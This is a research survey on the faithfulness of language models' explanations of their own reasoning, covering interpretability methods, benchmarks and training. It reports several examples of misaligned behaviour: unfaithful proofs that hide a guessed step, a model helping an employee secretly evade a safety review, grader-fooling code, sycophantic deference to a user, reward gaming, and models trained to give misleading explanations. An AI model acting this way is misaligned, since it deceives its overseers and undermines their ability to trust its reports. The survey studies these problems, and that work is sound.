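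Arcuschin and colleagues found related unstated choices in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university maths competition. One problem was to find the whole numbers n for which an equation has solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of values for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The conclusion was right, but the text contained no such examination. When the researchers showed the model this step in a separate session, it judged the step invalid. The model may have guessed the answer or recognised the pattern, then written a proof that hid this. A reader checking each step would have spotted the gap, but could not have learned from the text how the model reached its conclusion.

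*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) therefore requires faithful reasoning both to influence the conclusion and to disclose all of its critical causes. The valuation would fail that standard if the owner's hopes had determined the growth rate. Changing the arithmetic could not reveal this, because the arithmetic does produce the final figure. An experimenter would have to delete the owner's remark about selling and see whether the model still assumed 8 percent growth.

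The argument from difficulty may also apply to fewer problems over time. Mayne and colleagues expect more capable models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make their written explanations less necessary to their answers. They conclude that researchers should measure the accuracy even of explanations that play no part in producing the answer.

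## Checking explanations against the model's internal computation

If a model assumed 8 percent growth because the owner hoped to sell, its written reasoning might not reveal this. But information about that hope must have been carried in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, start with a claim about what some of these unlabelled numbers represent, such as the owner's wish for a high price. They need evidence for that claim before they can use it to check the model's explanation.

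### Describing what a neuron responds to

The simplest claims describe when one part of a network becomes active. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, scored such descriptions for neurons, single units whose activation varies from token to token. GPT-4 read passages of text and a neuron's activations on them, then wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A simulator, also GPT-4, used only the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

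OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, a small early language model. The company acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing how the neurons responded to them.

A description that is too broad can also have a high correlation. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A feature is a pattern of activations that seems to stand for one thing, and it may involve many neurons. Suppose a text of 100 tokens contains "stop" ten times, six of them after "don't" or "won't", and the feature has the value 1 at those six tokens and 0 elsewhere. A simulator given the description "the word stop" would predict 1 at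 all ten. The correlation would be 0.76, even though four of those ten predictions would be wrong. The correlation would be 1 if every "stop" in the text followed "don't" or "won't".

Later researchers therefore used detection tests, in which a model reads the description and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. The tester can then measure precision, the share of the chosen texts that activate the feature, separately from recall, the share of the activating texts that the model chose. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after a negative word such as "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also covers "stop" without a negative word. The description "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses every "won't stop".

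Even a description with no errors shows only when the feature is active, not whether it affects the model's answer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested both the accuracy of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and the neurons' effect on GPT-2 XL, the model that contained them. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on how GPT-2 XL handled the concepts they supposedly represented.

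### Replacing activations

Researchers use activation patching to test whether activations at a particular place in a network causally affect the model's answer. Suppose a model answers "no heart disease" for a man of 45 and "heart disease" for a man of 70 with the same test results. Researchers run the model on the older man's description and save the activations. They then run it on the younger man's description, but at one place in the network they replace the new activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "heart disease", the activations at that place carry information about age that affects the answer. Changing the age in the text would also show that age matters, but patching shows where in the network the information has its effect.

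An experimenter could instead set the activations to zero or add random noise. But the model might never produce such values on its own, so a changed answer might only show that the experimenter had disrupted the model. Patching reduces this risk because the substituted activations come from a real input.

Patching can also test a claim about a whole circuit, which is a set of components and connections that supposedly performs a task. One much-studied task is to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The experimenter leaves the circuit alone, replaces the activations everywhere else, and checks whether the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". She measures the preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)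 define the circuit's sufficiency as the share of the full model's performance that it achieves alone:

sufficiency = m(C) / m(N)

where m(N) is the logit difference in the full network and m(C) is the difference with only the circuit intact. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4.0 and the circuit alone prefers it by 3.4, the sufficiency is 3.4/4.0 = 0.85.

Part of that 3.4 might not come from the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore subtract the score of an empty circuit, in which the experimenter has replaced every component:

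f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If the empty circuit scores 0, f is still 0.85. If it scores 1.0, f is 2.4/3.0, or 0.80.

A circuit can recover most of the performance without being necessary for it. If the experimenter replaces the activations inside the circuit instead and the model still favors "Mary" by 2.5, it has lost only 37.5 percent of its performance, so other parts of the network must be able to produce much of the same effect. Barez and colleagues note that such redundancy is common in language models. It causes the same difficulty as in the example of the family with two separate reasons for a housing refusal.

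### What the MIB benchmark found

Researchers had been testing their circuits on different tasks with different formulas, which made their methods hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests every method with the same tasks, models and substitute inputs. A circuit that contains the whole network always scores 1, so Mueller and colleagues use each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them, and measure the average gap between f and 1.

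Connections chosen at random had an average gap of about 0.7. The best general method had gaps of between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the model and task, with the largest gap on difficult school science questions. It estimates the effects of patching from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations. Patching every connection would take a separate run of the model for each one. Exact patching did not always do better, partly because it tests each connection alone, and removing many together can have a different effect.

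Half of the score under this formula comes from circuits with more than half of the network's connections, so a method can score well without finding circuits small enough for a person to understand. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a circuit that they knew in advance. The best method distinguished the circuit's connections from the others fairly well (0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

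MIB's other half tests claims about particular steps in a computation. The researchers write down a simple procedure the model might be following and look for activations that correspond to one of its steps. They then swap those activations between two inputs and check whether the model's answer changes as the procedure predicts.

In the school method of addition, a pupil working out 17 + 25 adds the last digits to get 12, writes 2, carries the 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. Suppose an experimenter has found activations that seem to hold the carried digit. She runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces those activations with the ones from 30 + 47. If these activations do hold the carried digit, the model should now answer 32, as a pupil who forgot to carry would. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the predicted answer.

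For multiple-choice questions, the researchers proposed that models first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. The most successful method for locating this position in the activations was trained on examples of the proposed procedure. At the best place it found in each model, between 84 and 96 percent of swaps gave the predicted answer. The same method did much worse at locating the carried digit. Its best result was 37 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which was no better than chance, and 66 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which Mueller and colleagues call only a faint sign of success. They suggest that these models may have no carrying step, or may represent the carried digit in a form the methods could not detect.

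Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, were no better in these tests than the model's ordinary neurons at isolating the steps the researchers had proposed, even though people often find the features easier to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

### A model that says it carried the one

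Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 is a claim about this step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how features in the network influence one another and the output. For this sum, the researchers found the approximate path and the last-digit path described earlier. The last digits are 6 and 9, so the answer must end in 5. The only number between 90 and 100 that ends in 5 is 95, so any estimate in that range is enough to find the answer without carrying.

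The evidence against Claude's claim to have carried the 1 came from the intermediate steps of its computation. Its answers to other sums could not have shown that the claim was false, because carrying the 1 gives the same totals as the method it used.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a definition that fits this case. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. To be explanatorily faithful, it must also match the steps in between. They treat the explanation as a procedure that someone could run, and compare the two layer by layer:

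sᵢ ≈ xᵢ for each layer i and each input in D

where xᵢ stands for the model's activations at layer i, sᵢ for the activations that the explanation predicts there, and D for the set of inputs that the explanation covers. The closer the match, the more faithful the explanation. The school method of addition is behaviourally faithful to Claude on ordinary sums but not explanatorily faithful. (This is a stricter use of "explanatory" than Mayne and colleagues'.)

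A copy of the whole network would match its computation perfectly, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to compress the computation in a way that helps people understand it. They acknowledge that this may not always be possible. Explaining networks this way depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the procedures that networks learn.

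Their definition is too demanding to apply directly to most self-explanations. For example, "I carried the 1" doesn't predict the activations at any layer. To test it, someone has to translate it into a procedure, decide which step to look for, and find activations that might correspond to that step. If the search fails, the explanation may be false, or the translation or search method may be flawed. The evidence against Claude's account is stronger than a failed search for a carried digit, because the researchers found that Claude used a different procedure.

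### Looking for the concepts that an explanation names

Anthropic's researchers worked through the addition case by hand. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automate a simpler check. A helper model lists the concepts that an explanation cites, and the researchers test each one against the target model's activations. The score is the share of cited concepts that pass:

F = (number of cited concepts that matter internally) / (number of cited concepts)

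An explanation that cites four concepts, three of which matter, scores 0.75. An explanation that cites only one of the three scores 1, so the measure penalises false reasons but not missing ones.

The test for what matters depends on the task. One set of questions required two steps, such as naming the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona* (Ingmar Bergman, from Sweden). If the model's explanation named Bergman, the researchers examined the activations at the end of the film's title using Patchscopes, a technique in which a language model puts the content of an activation into words. An explanation passed if the name it gave appeared in any of these descriptions.

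When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, 69 percent of its explanations passed, compared with 60 percent when it answered wrongly. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 51 and 33 percent. Even the best of these models answered only 22 percent of the questions correctly.

This test can be wrong in two ways. A model might represent Bergman without using him to get to Sweden, or Patchscopes might miss him when the model does use him. When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, its explanation named the right intermediate person or thing 78 percent of the time, but the researchers found it in the activations only 65 percent of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes take a shortcut, such as a direct association between the film and the country. A model that took this shortcut could still recall Bergman when asked to explain its answer, and its explanation would be factually correct but unfaithful.

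The researchers used a stronger test when the model sorted news articles and legal documents into categories. To find the direction in the activations that represents a concept, they took the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracted the average for texts that don't. They then removed this direction from the model's activations, with increasing strength, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. They gave a concept credit only if the change was statistically significant. Because the test intervenes on the activations, it gives evidence that the model used the concept and didn't merely represent it. The test can still mislead if the direction also captures something else that tends to occur in the same texts.

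| Model | News articles | Legal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 94.8% |

The table shows the average scores for correct answers. Larger Gemma models were not consistently more faithful, and Mistral scored highest on legal documents but not on news. On news articles, the unfaithful explanations often cited business concepts for an article the model had labelled world news, or the reverse.

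Bhan and colleagues could also partly tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones using the activations at the end of the explanation. When they pushed the activations in the "faithful" direction, 9 to 11 percent of the unfaithful explanations on the two-step questions became faithful. That figure excludes any faithful explanations that the push made unfaithful.

### Investigating behaviour in real conversations

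NeuroFaith relies on a tool that reads activations, and so do many other checks. If such tools reveal why a model did something, they should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It collects unexpected behaviour and works out its causes by experiment, in four steps:

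1. Sample. The target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 percent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether any given answer shows the behaviour.
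3. Investigate. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments, some of them to rule out rival explanations.
4. Verify. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

The function with the misleading parameter names "max" and "min" came from one of these investigations. A user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script in which randomNum(10, 2) picks one of the ten whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said the range was 2 to 9. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

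Other causes were just as specific. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead. Another model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, but stopped when the experimenters deleted an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

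Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results of the experiments as the truth, rather than the investigator's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. For each investigation, they wrote up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. They discarded vague causes, results they couldn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma 3 27B, this left 1,294 claims.

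### Three tools that did not help

A predictor model read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in free text. The third was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. In earlier studies, all three kinds of tool had helped investigators look for secrets or hidden goals that researchers had trained into a model.

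The table shows how well each predictor distinguished true claims about Gemma from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

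None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's score clearly worse. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, with more and fewer consultations, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The result is more credible because several of the researchers helped build the activation oracle or the natural-language autoencoder, so they had no obvious motive to make the tools look bad.

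The predictors did take the tools' output into account, and this sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user said the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, and the predictor correctly became more doubtful of the claim.

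In another case, a user asked what goals people set when they stream on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated function. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers. With these descriptions, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had answered correctly when it saw only the conversation.

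Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what the model represents without showing how one thing leads to another. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. When the researchers searched the outputs for 479 true claims, they found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of true claims, but also for 30 percent of false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor had learned from the conversation.

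The tools also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones. The predictor seems to have treated finding nothing in the tool's output as evidence against an influence, even though real influences rarely appeared there.

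### How much the negative result covers

The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could patch activations or edit the prompt would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against activation patching. They also don't know how high a score was possible, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. The missing information may be in the activations, in which case researchers may need better tools to find it, or it may be recoverable only from the network's connections.

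The earlier successes may have depended on the artificial models. When researchers train a model to keep a word secret, the word tends to show up in its activations even though it isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt that didn't stand out.

In a summary of the work, the researchers discuss how Anthropic uses such tools in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The behaviour studied there is often more sophisticated, such as writing code to fool an automated grader, and a model might represent it more clearly than a coding slip. The tools may also show what a model believed or noticed, which is a different question from what caused its behaviour, though the two are hard to separate. For example, finding that a model thought its way around a restriction was legitimate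 is reassuring only if the model would not have done the same thing without that belief. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on the tools are only "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by intervening.

Karvonen and colleagues tested one defence of the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had supposedly done this, described only the behaviour to two Claude models whose training data predated the publication, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. Four cases are few, but the results suggest that choosing between plausible explanations is often harder than thinking of them. The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour.

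### Separating what a tool adds from what a question reveals

Comparing each tool with a reader of the conversation guards against crediting the tool for something that was already visible. A tool can also get undeserved credit when the model would explain its rule if asked, because an investigator may then find the rule without the tool's help. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, calls this the elicitation confounder.

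Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a policy. Each copy saw ten details and followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. Under one rule, the model broke the policy when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to cite details that had nothing to do with the rule, such as the user's trust score. The rest had no training in explanation.

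An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to work out the rule behind them. A second AI model then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often the predictions were right, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

| Extra information | Models not trained to explain | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
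| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave misleading explanations or had not learned to explain themselves, the best tool was relevance patching, which traces the output back through the network to score how much each detail of the input contributed. It improved accuracy by about 4 or 5 percentage points. Simple gradients helped a little less, and the other tools made no reliable difference.

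Relevance patching helped more with finding which details mattered than with predicting decisions. For models not trained in explanation, it raised a combined measure of precision and recall for the relevant details from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. An investigator who knows that risk matters may still get the threshold wrong and so mispredict many decisions.

To see why the tools differed, the researchers compared each tool's scores for the details of a car. Relevance patching's scores depended mostly on whether a detail was part of the hidden rule. The logit lens translates activations in the middle of the network into likely next words. Its scores depended mostly on which detail was being scored, so "brand" might always score higher than "colour" whether or not the model used either. Such a tool shows that the model has registered the car's brand, which could already be assumed from the prompt.

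This agrees well with Karvonen and colleagues' explanation of their own result. In both experiments, tools that describe what a model represents added little, and in Pando the tools that helped were those that estimate how much the output depends on each part of the input. CHIVE's comparison didn't include a tool of that kind, so whether one would help with natural behaviour is unknown. Pando's rules were also much simpler than the reasons behind most decisions, and the researchers had trained them into a small model. Even so, an AI agent that spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator gained only 1 or 2 percentage points over relevance patching.

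## Training models to explain themselves accurately

Researchers can also use a score for explanations as a reward in training. This tests the score as well as the model, because a higher score could mean either that the model's explanations have become more accurate or only that it has learned to score well. Siegel and colleagues warn that tests like theirs are vulnerable to the second outcome. They insert adjectives and adverbs into questions, so a model could raise its score by writing explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs.

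### Rewarding reasoning that a predictor can use

Hase and Potts developed Counterfactual Simulation Training, which rewards a chain of thought if it lets a predictor foresee the model's answer to a changed question. Each round has five steps:

1. The experimenters pair each question with a changed version. In one setting, the original contains a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed version leaves it out.
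2. The model reasons about both versions and answers them.
3. Another language model, the predictor, reads the original question with the model's reasoning and answer, and guesses the answer to the changed version. The reasoning counts as faithful if the guess is right.
4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites the unfaithful reasoning so that it openly states the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to write a version that leads the predictor to the right guess.
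5. Training makes the model more likely to write the faithful reasoning and less likely to write the unfaithful reasoning.

The last step adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −R log p(good) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad))

where p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the model writes the faithful and the unfaithful reasoning, each with its answer. The weight R is larger when the reasoning corrected a guess that the predictor would otherwise have got wrong, or spoiled one it would have got right.

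Hase and Potts used their geometric-mean score, which also penalises false mentions. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points on exam questions with planted cues, and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. In one of those four sets, the predictor detected 12 percent of the answers that a cue had changed before training and 87 percent after it, with a false alarm rate below 3 percent. A predictor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

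In one question, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving for breakfast. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her on the grounds that the matter was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. The method rewards the model for admitting that it deferred to the user, but doesn't discourage it from deferring.

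The predictor's accuracy rose much less, by about 2 points, when a language model made more varied changes to the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of the four sets of questions, accuracy rose even for a predictor that couldn't see the reasoning, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. There was no gain on general exam questions.

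Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue in the second question instead of the first, so the model had to describe in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. Because it couldn't predict what would change, it ended up guessing which cue to discuss. A user who asks an open-ended "why" question is often in a similar position, since she may not know which what-if questions will matter to her later.

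The method also worked poorly with cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. For the largest Qwen3 model in the study, the score rose from 34 to 72 percent with cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent with cues against one. Hase and Potts had trained the model on these same four cues, and it fitted the training examples perfectly, so it seems to have memorised them without learning to handle new questions. They suspect the negative wording is the cause, since earlier research found that language models handle negation poorly.

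### Rewarding mentions of what mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* turns the Phi-CCT into a reward. The experimenters insert either a random word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The model then writes 16 explanations of its answer. An explanation gets 1 point if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring explanations more likely. Half of the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model gains nothing by always or never mentioning them.

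The table shows the Phi-CCT before and after training, first on new questions of the kinds used in training and then on two tasks the models had not trained on.

| Model | Insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
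| Qwen3-8B | Random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The two best scores, 0.664 and 0.691, come from different models, and both are for opinions. With random words, scores on new tasks stayed near zero. Opinions may be easier because they follow a few fixed templates and always recommend a wrong answer. With opinions, but not with random words, a model could score well by mentioning the opinion whenever its answer agrees with it, which anyone reading the conversation could also do.

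The researchers also tried supervised training, in which a model learns from correct answers. They named the inserted word or opinion and asked the model, yes or no, whether that had changed its answer. Qwen3-8B became fairly good at this, with the correlation between its replies and the truth rising from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. (These figures come from the paper's tables, which its text partly contradicts.) But when asked to explain their answers, the supervised models often gave generic explanations that left out influences they could detect.

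So a model can learn to recognise an influence when someone points to it, without learning to bring it up. This may be partly because the yes-or-no question names the factor, while an explanation requires the model to pick it out of everything in the original question. Supervised training also gave the models practice only in one-word replies.

The researchers checked for two kinds of gaming. A model might write less to avoid mentioning a harmless word by accident, or copy parts of the question to be sure of mentioning the right one. They found no significant increase in copying, but explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. The researchers acknowledge that shorter explanations may omit context that a human overseer needs.

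Neither check would catch an explanation that mentions the right word for no good reason. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the model must choose what he will want to do next. After the experimenters inserted the word "tutorially" into one option, the model's answer changed to making sure the directions were accurate. A trained model explained this answer by saying that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer, but it earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word.

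Another problem is that the researchers identified the influential insertions only once, using the untrained model. If training changed the model's decisions, the model was rewarded for explaining decisions it no longer made. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels.

### Training on causes found in real conversations

In both methods, the experimenters chose the influences. *Would this change your answer?* instead trained models on the results of CHIVE's experiments, where the causes came from ordinary prompts. Qwen3-8B learned from investigations by Claude Opus, so it may simply have absorbed some of the stronger model's ability. That concern doesn't apply to the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which learned from investigations it had carried out on itself.

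The researchers tried two kinds of training. In the first, the model saw one of its own conversations and answered yes or no to whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Each model was trained on around 40,000 of these examples. In the second, the model learned to write a full explanation of the behaviour, listing the causes and the experiments that supported them.

Yes-or-no training carried over to conversations from a different source, an automated tool that probes models for bad behaviour. It also carried over to planted hints, which the training had never targeted. The question in these tests was whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. Its answer always matched the hint, so checking for a match couldn't help.

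The table shows how often each model said that a hint had influenced it, before and after training. The hints were users' opinions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute.

| Model | Form of reply | When the hint mattered | When it made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Yes or no | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Explanation | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes or no | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
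| Qwen3.5-397B | Explanation | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% |

Before yes-or-no training, Qwen3-8B always attributed its answer to the hint, but afterward it did so mostly when the hint had affected the answer. The larger model still very rarely answered yes after training. But on exam questions with planted cues, it detected 45 percent of the real influences, up from 19 percent, with almost no false alarms.

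Training with full explanations worked less well. The smaller model learned to cite the user's opinion in more than four out of five explanations, whether or not the opinion had mattered. A test that counted only mentions of influential hints would have shown a rise from 1 to 84 percent. The larger model learned to distinguish influential hints from harmless ones to some extent, and its accuracy across both kinds rose from 59 to 68 percent. Most of that gain came from the personal disputes. On exam questions, it cited influential hints much more often (70 percent, up from 38) but also cited harmless ones more often (29 percent, up from 3), so its accuracy rose only from about 68 to 71 percent.

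The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested five predictors, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and attribute the harm to explanations that confidently named specific edits but were often wrong. A strong predictor could already infer a good deal from the conversation, so relying on these explanations was more likely to make its predictions worse.

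The training examples may have encouraged this confidence. They were reports full of measured results, such as how often an error occurred after a parameter was renamed, so a model that imitates them has to state results for experiments it never ran. But this can't be the whole reason, since the researchers also tried training on a short paragraph about the cause and found no consistent difference.

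### How training can raise a score in the wrong way

*Self-CTRL* describes gaming that occurred in practice. The researchers asked a model how it handled certain kinds of requests, and rewarded it when its stated rule matched its behaviour. The model often settled on the rule "be safe" for everything. This may have been true by the model's own idea of safety, but nobody could tell from it which requests the model would refuse.

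To discourage vague rules, the researchers asked for specific details and had several judge models with conflicting ethical outlooks decide whether each response followed the rule. The judges should disagree more when a rule is vague. With these safeguards, training made Llama 3.1 8B's rules much more informative. When another model used the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92 percent of them, up from 36 percent before training. The safeguards worked less well for Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused anything, so the training data could not show where a vague rule went wrong.

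A model can also become more consistent by changing its behaviour to fit its explanations. When *Self-CTRL* trained Llama's behaviour instead of its stated rules, the success rate of attacks designed to draw out harmful responses fell from 15 percent to 0.5 percent. However, the rules still did not help a predictor tell which requests the model would refuse.

Counterfactual Simulation Training can accidentally teach a model to follow cues more often. A predictor that can't see the model's reasoning seldom guesses that a cue changed the answer, so reasoning that admits the influence is especially helpful and gets extra weight. But the same training example also contains an answer that follows the cue, and the model can learn to do the same if the weight is too high. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models.

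*Why2Speak* (2026) reports an unsuccessful attempt to reward models for changing their decisions when the experimenters disturbed their written reasoning. A model can earn this reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content. Training did not measurably improve faithfulness, or even the kind of dependence that the reward targeted. Repeating the training with different random starting points affected the results more than changing the reward did, which is a reason for caution about gains from a single run.

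### Self-knowledge, disclosure or a fit to the test

Even without gaming, a model may score higher because it has learned more about what influences it, because it now reports more of what it could already detect, or because it has learned a pattern that works only on the test.

When Hase and Potts described their test to the largest Qwen3 model and asked for reasoning that would pass it, the score rose by 11 points without any training. The model must already have been able to identify some of the influences it normally left out. Training raised the score by 36 points, and the 25 points beyond the gain from prompting could reflect new knowledge or a stronger habit of disclosure. Counting how often the trained model mentions influences that didn't affect its answer would show whether such a habit is indiscriminate.

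To detect a fit to the test, researchers can train a model on one measure and score it on another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) defines the gain transfer from measure i to measure j as

δ(i, j) = fⱼ(c′) − fⱼ(c)

where c is the original model's reasoning, c′ is its reasoning after training on measure i, and fⱼ is the score on measure j. Suppose that training raises a model's score on the first measure from 0.05 to 0.60, but its score on the second stays at 0.30. The gain transfer is 0, which suggests that the model learned something specific to the first test. It isn't proof, because the two measures may capture different parts of a good explanation.

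*CRoS* reports that a model acknowledged more of the cues that had influenced it after training with a reward based on whether its answers depended on its reasoning. The reward did not take cues into account. The share it acknowledged rose from 20.2 percent to 34.0 percent, while training for correct answers alone lowered it to 18.8 percent. These figures don't show whether the model also began to cite cues that had not influenced it.

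On exam questions with cues that the model had not seen in training, Counterfactual Simulation Training scored 81 percent, compared with 67 percent for reinforcement learning without the rewritten reasoning. This shows that the model learned more than a list of cues. But Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted cues and general changes to a question. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, training on inserted random words helped little with inserted opinions, and vice versa. The paper's text says that Llama's training on random words carried over slightly to opinions, with a Phi-CCT of 0.178, and suggests that the model had partly learned an abstract rule. However, the paper's table lists that score for a model trained on opinions and tested on random words, and lists only 0.057 for the reverse.

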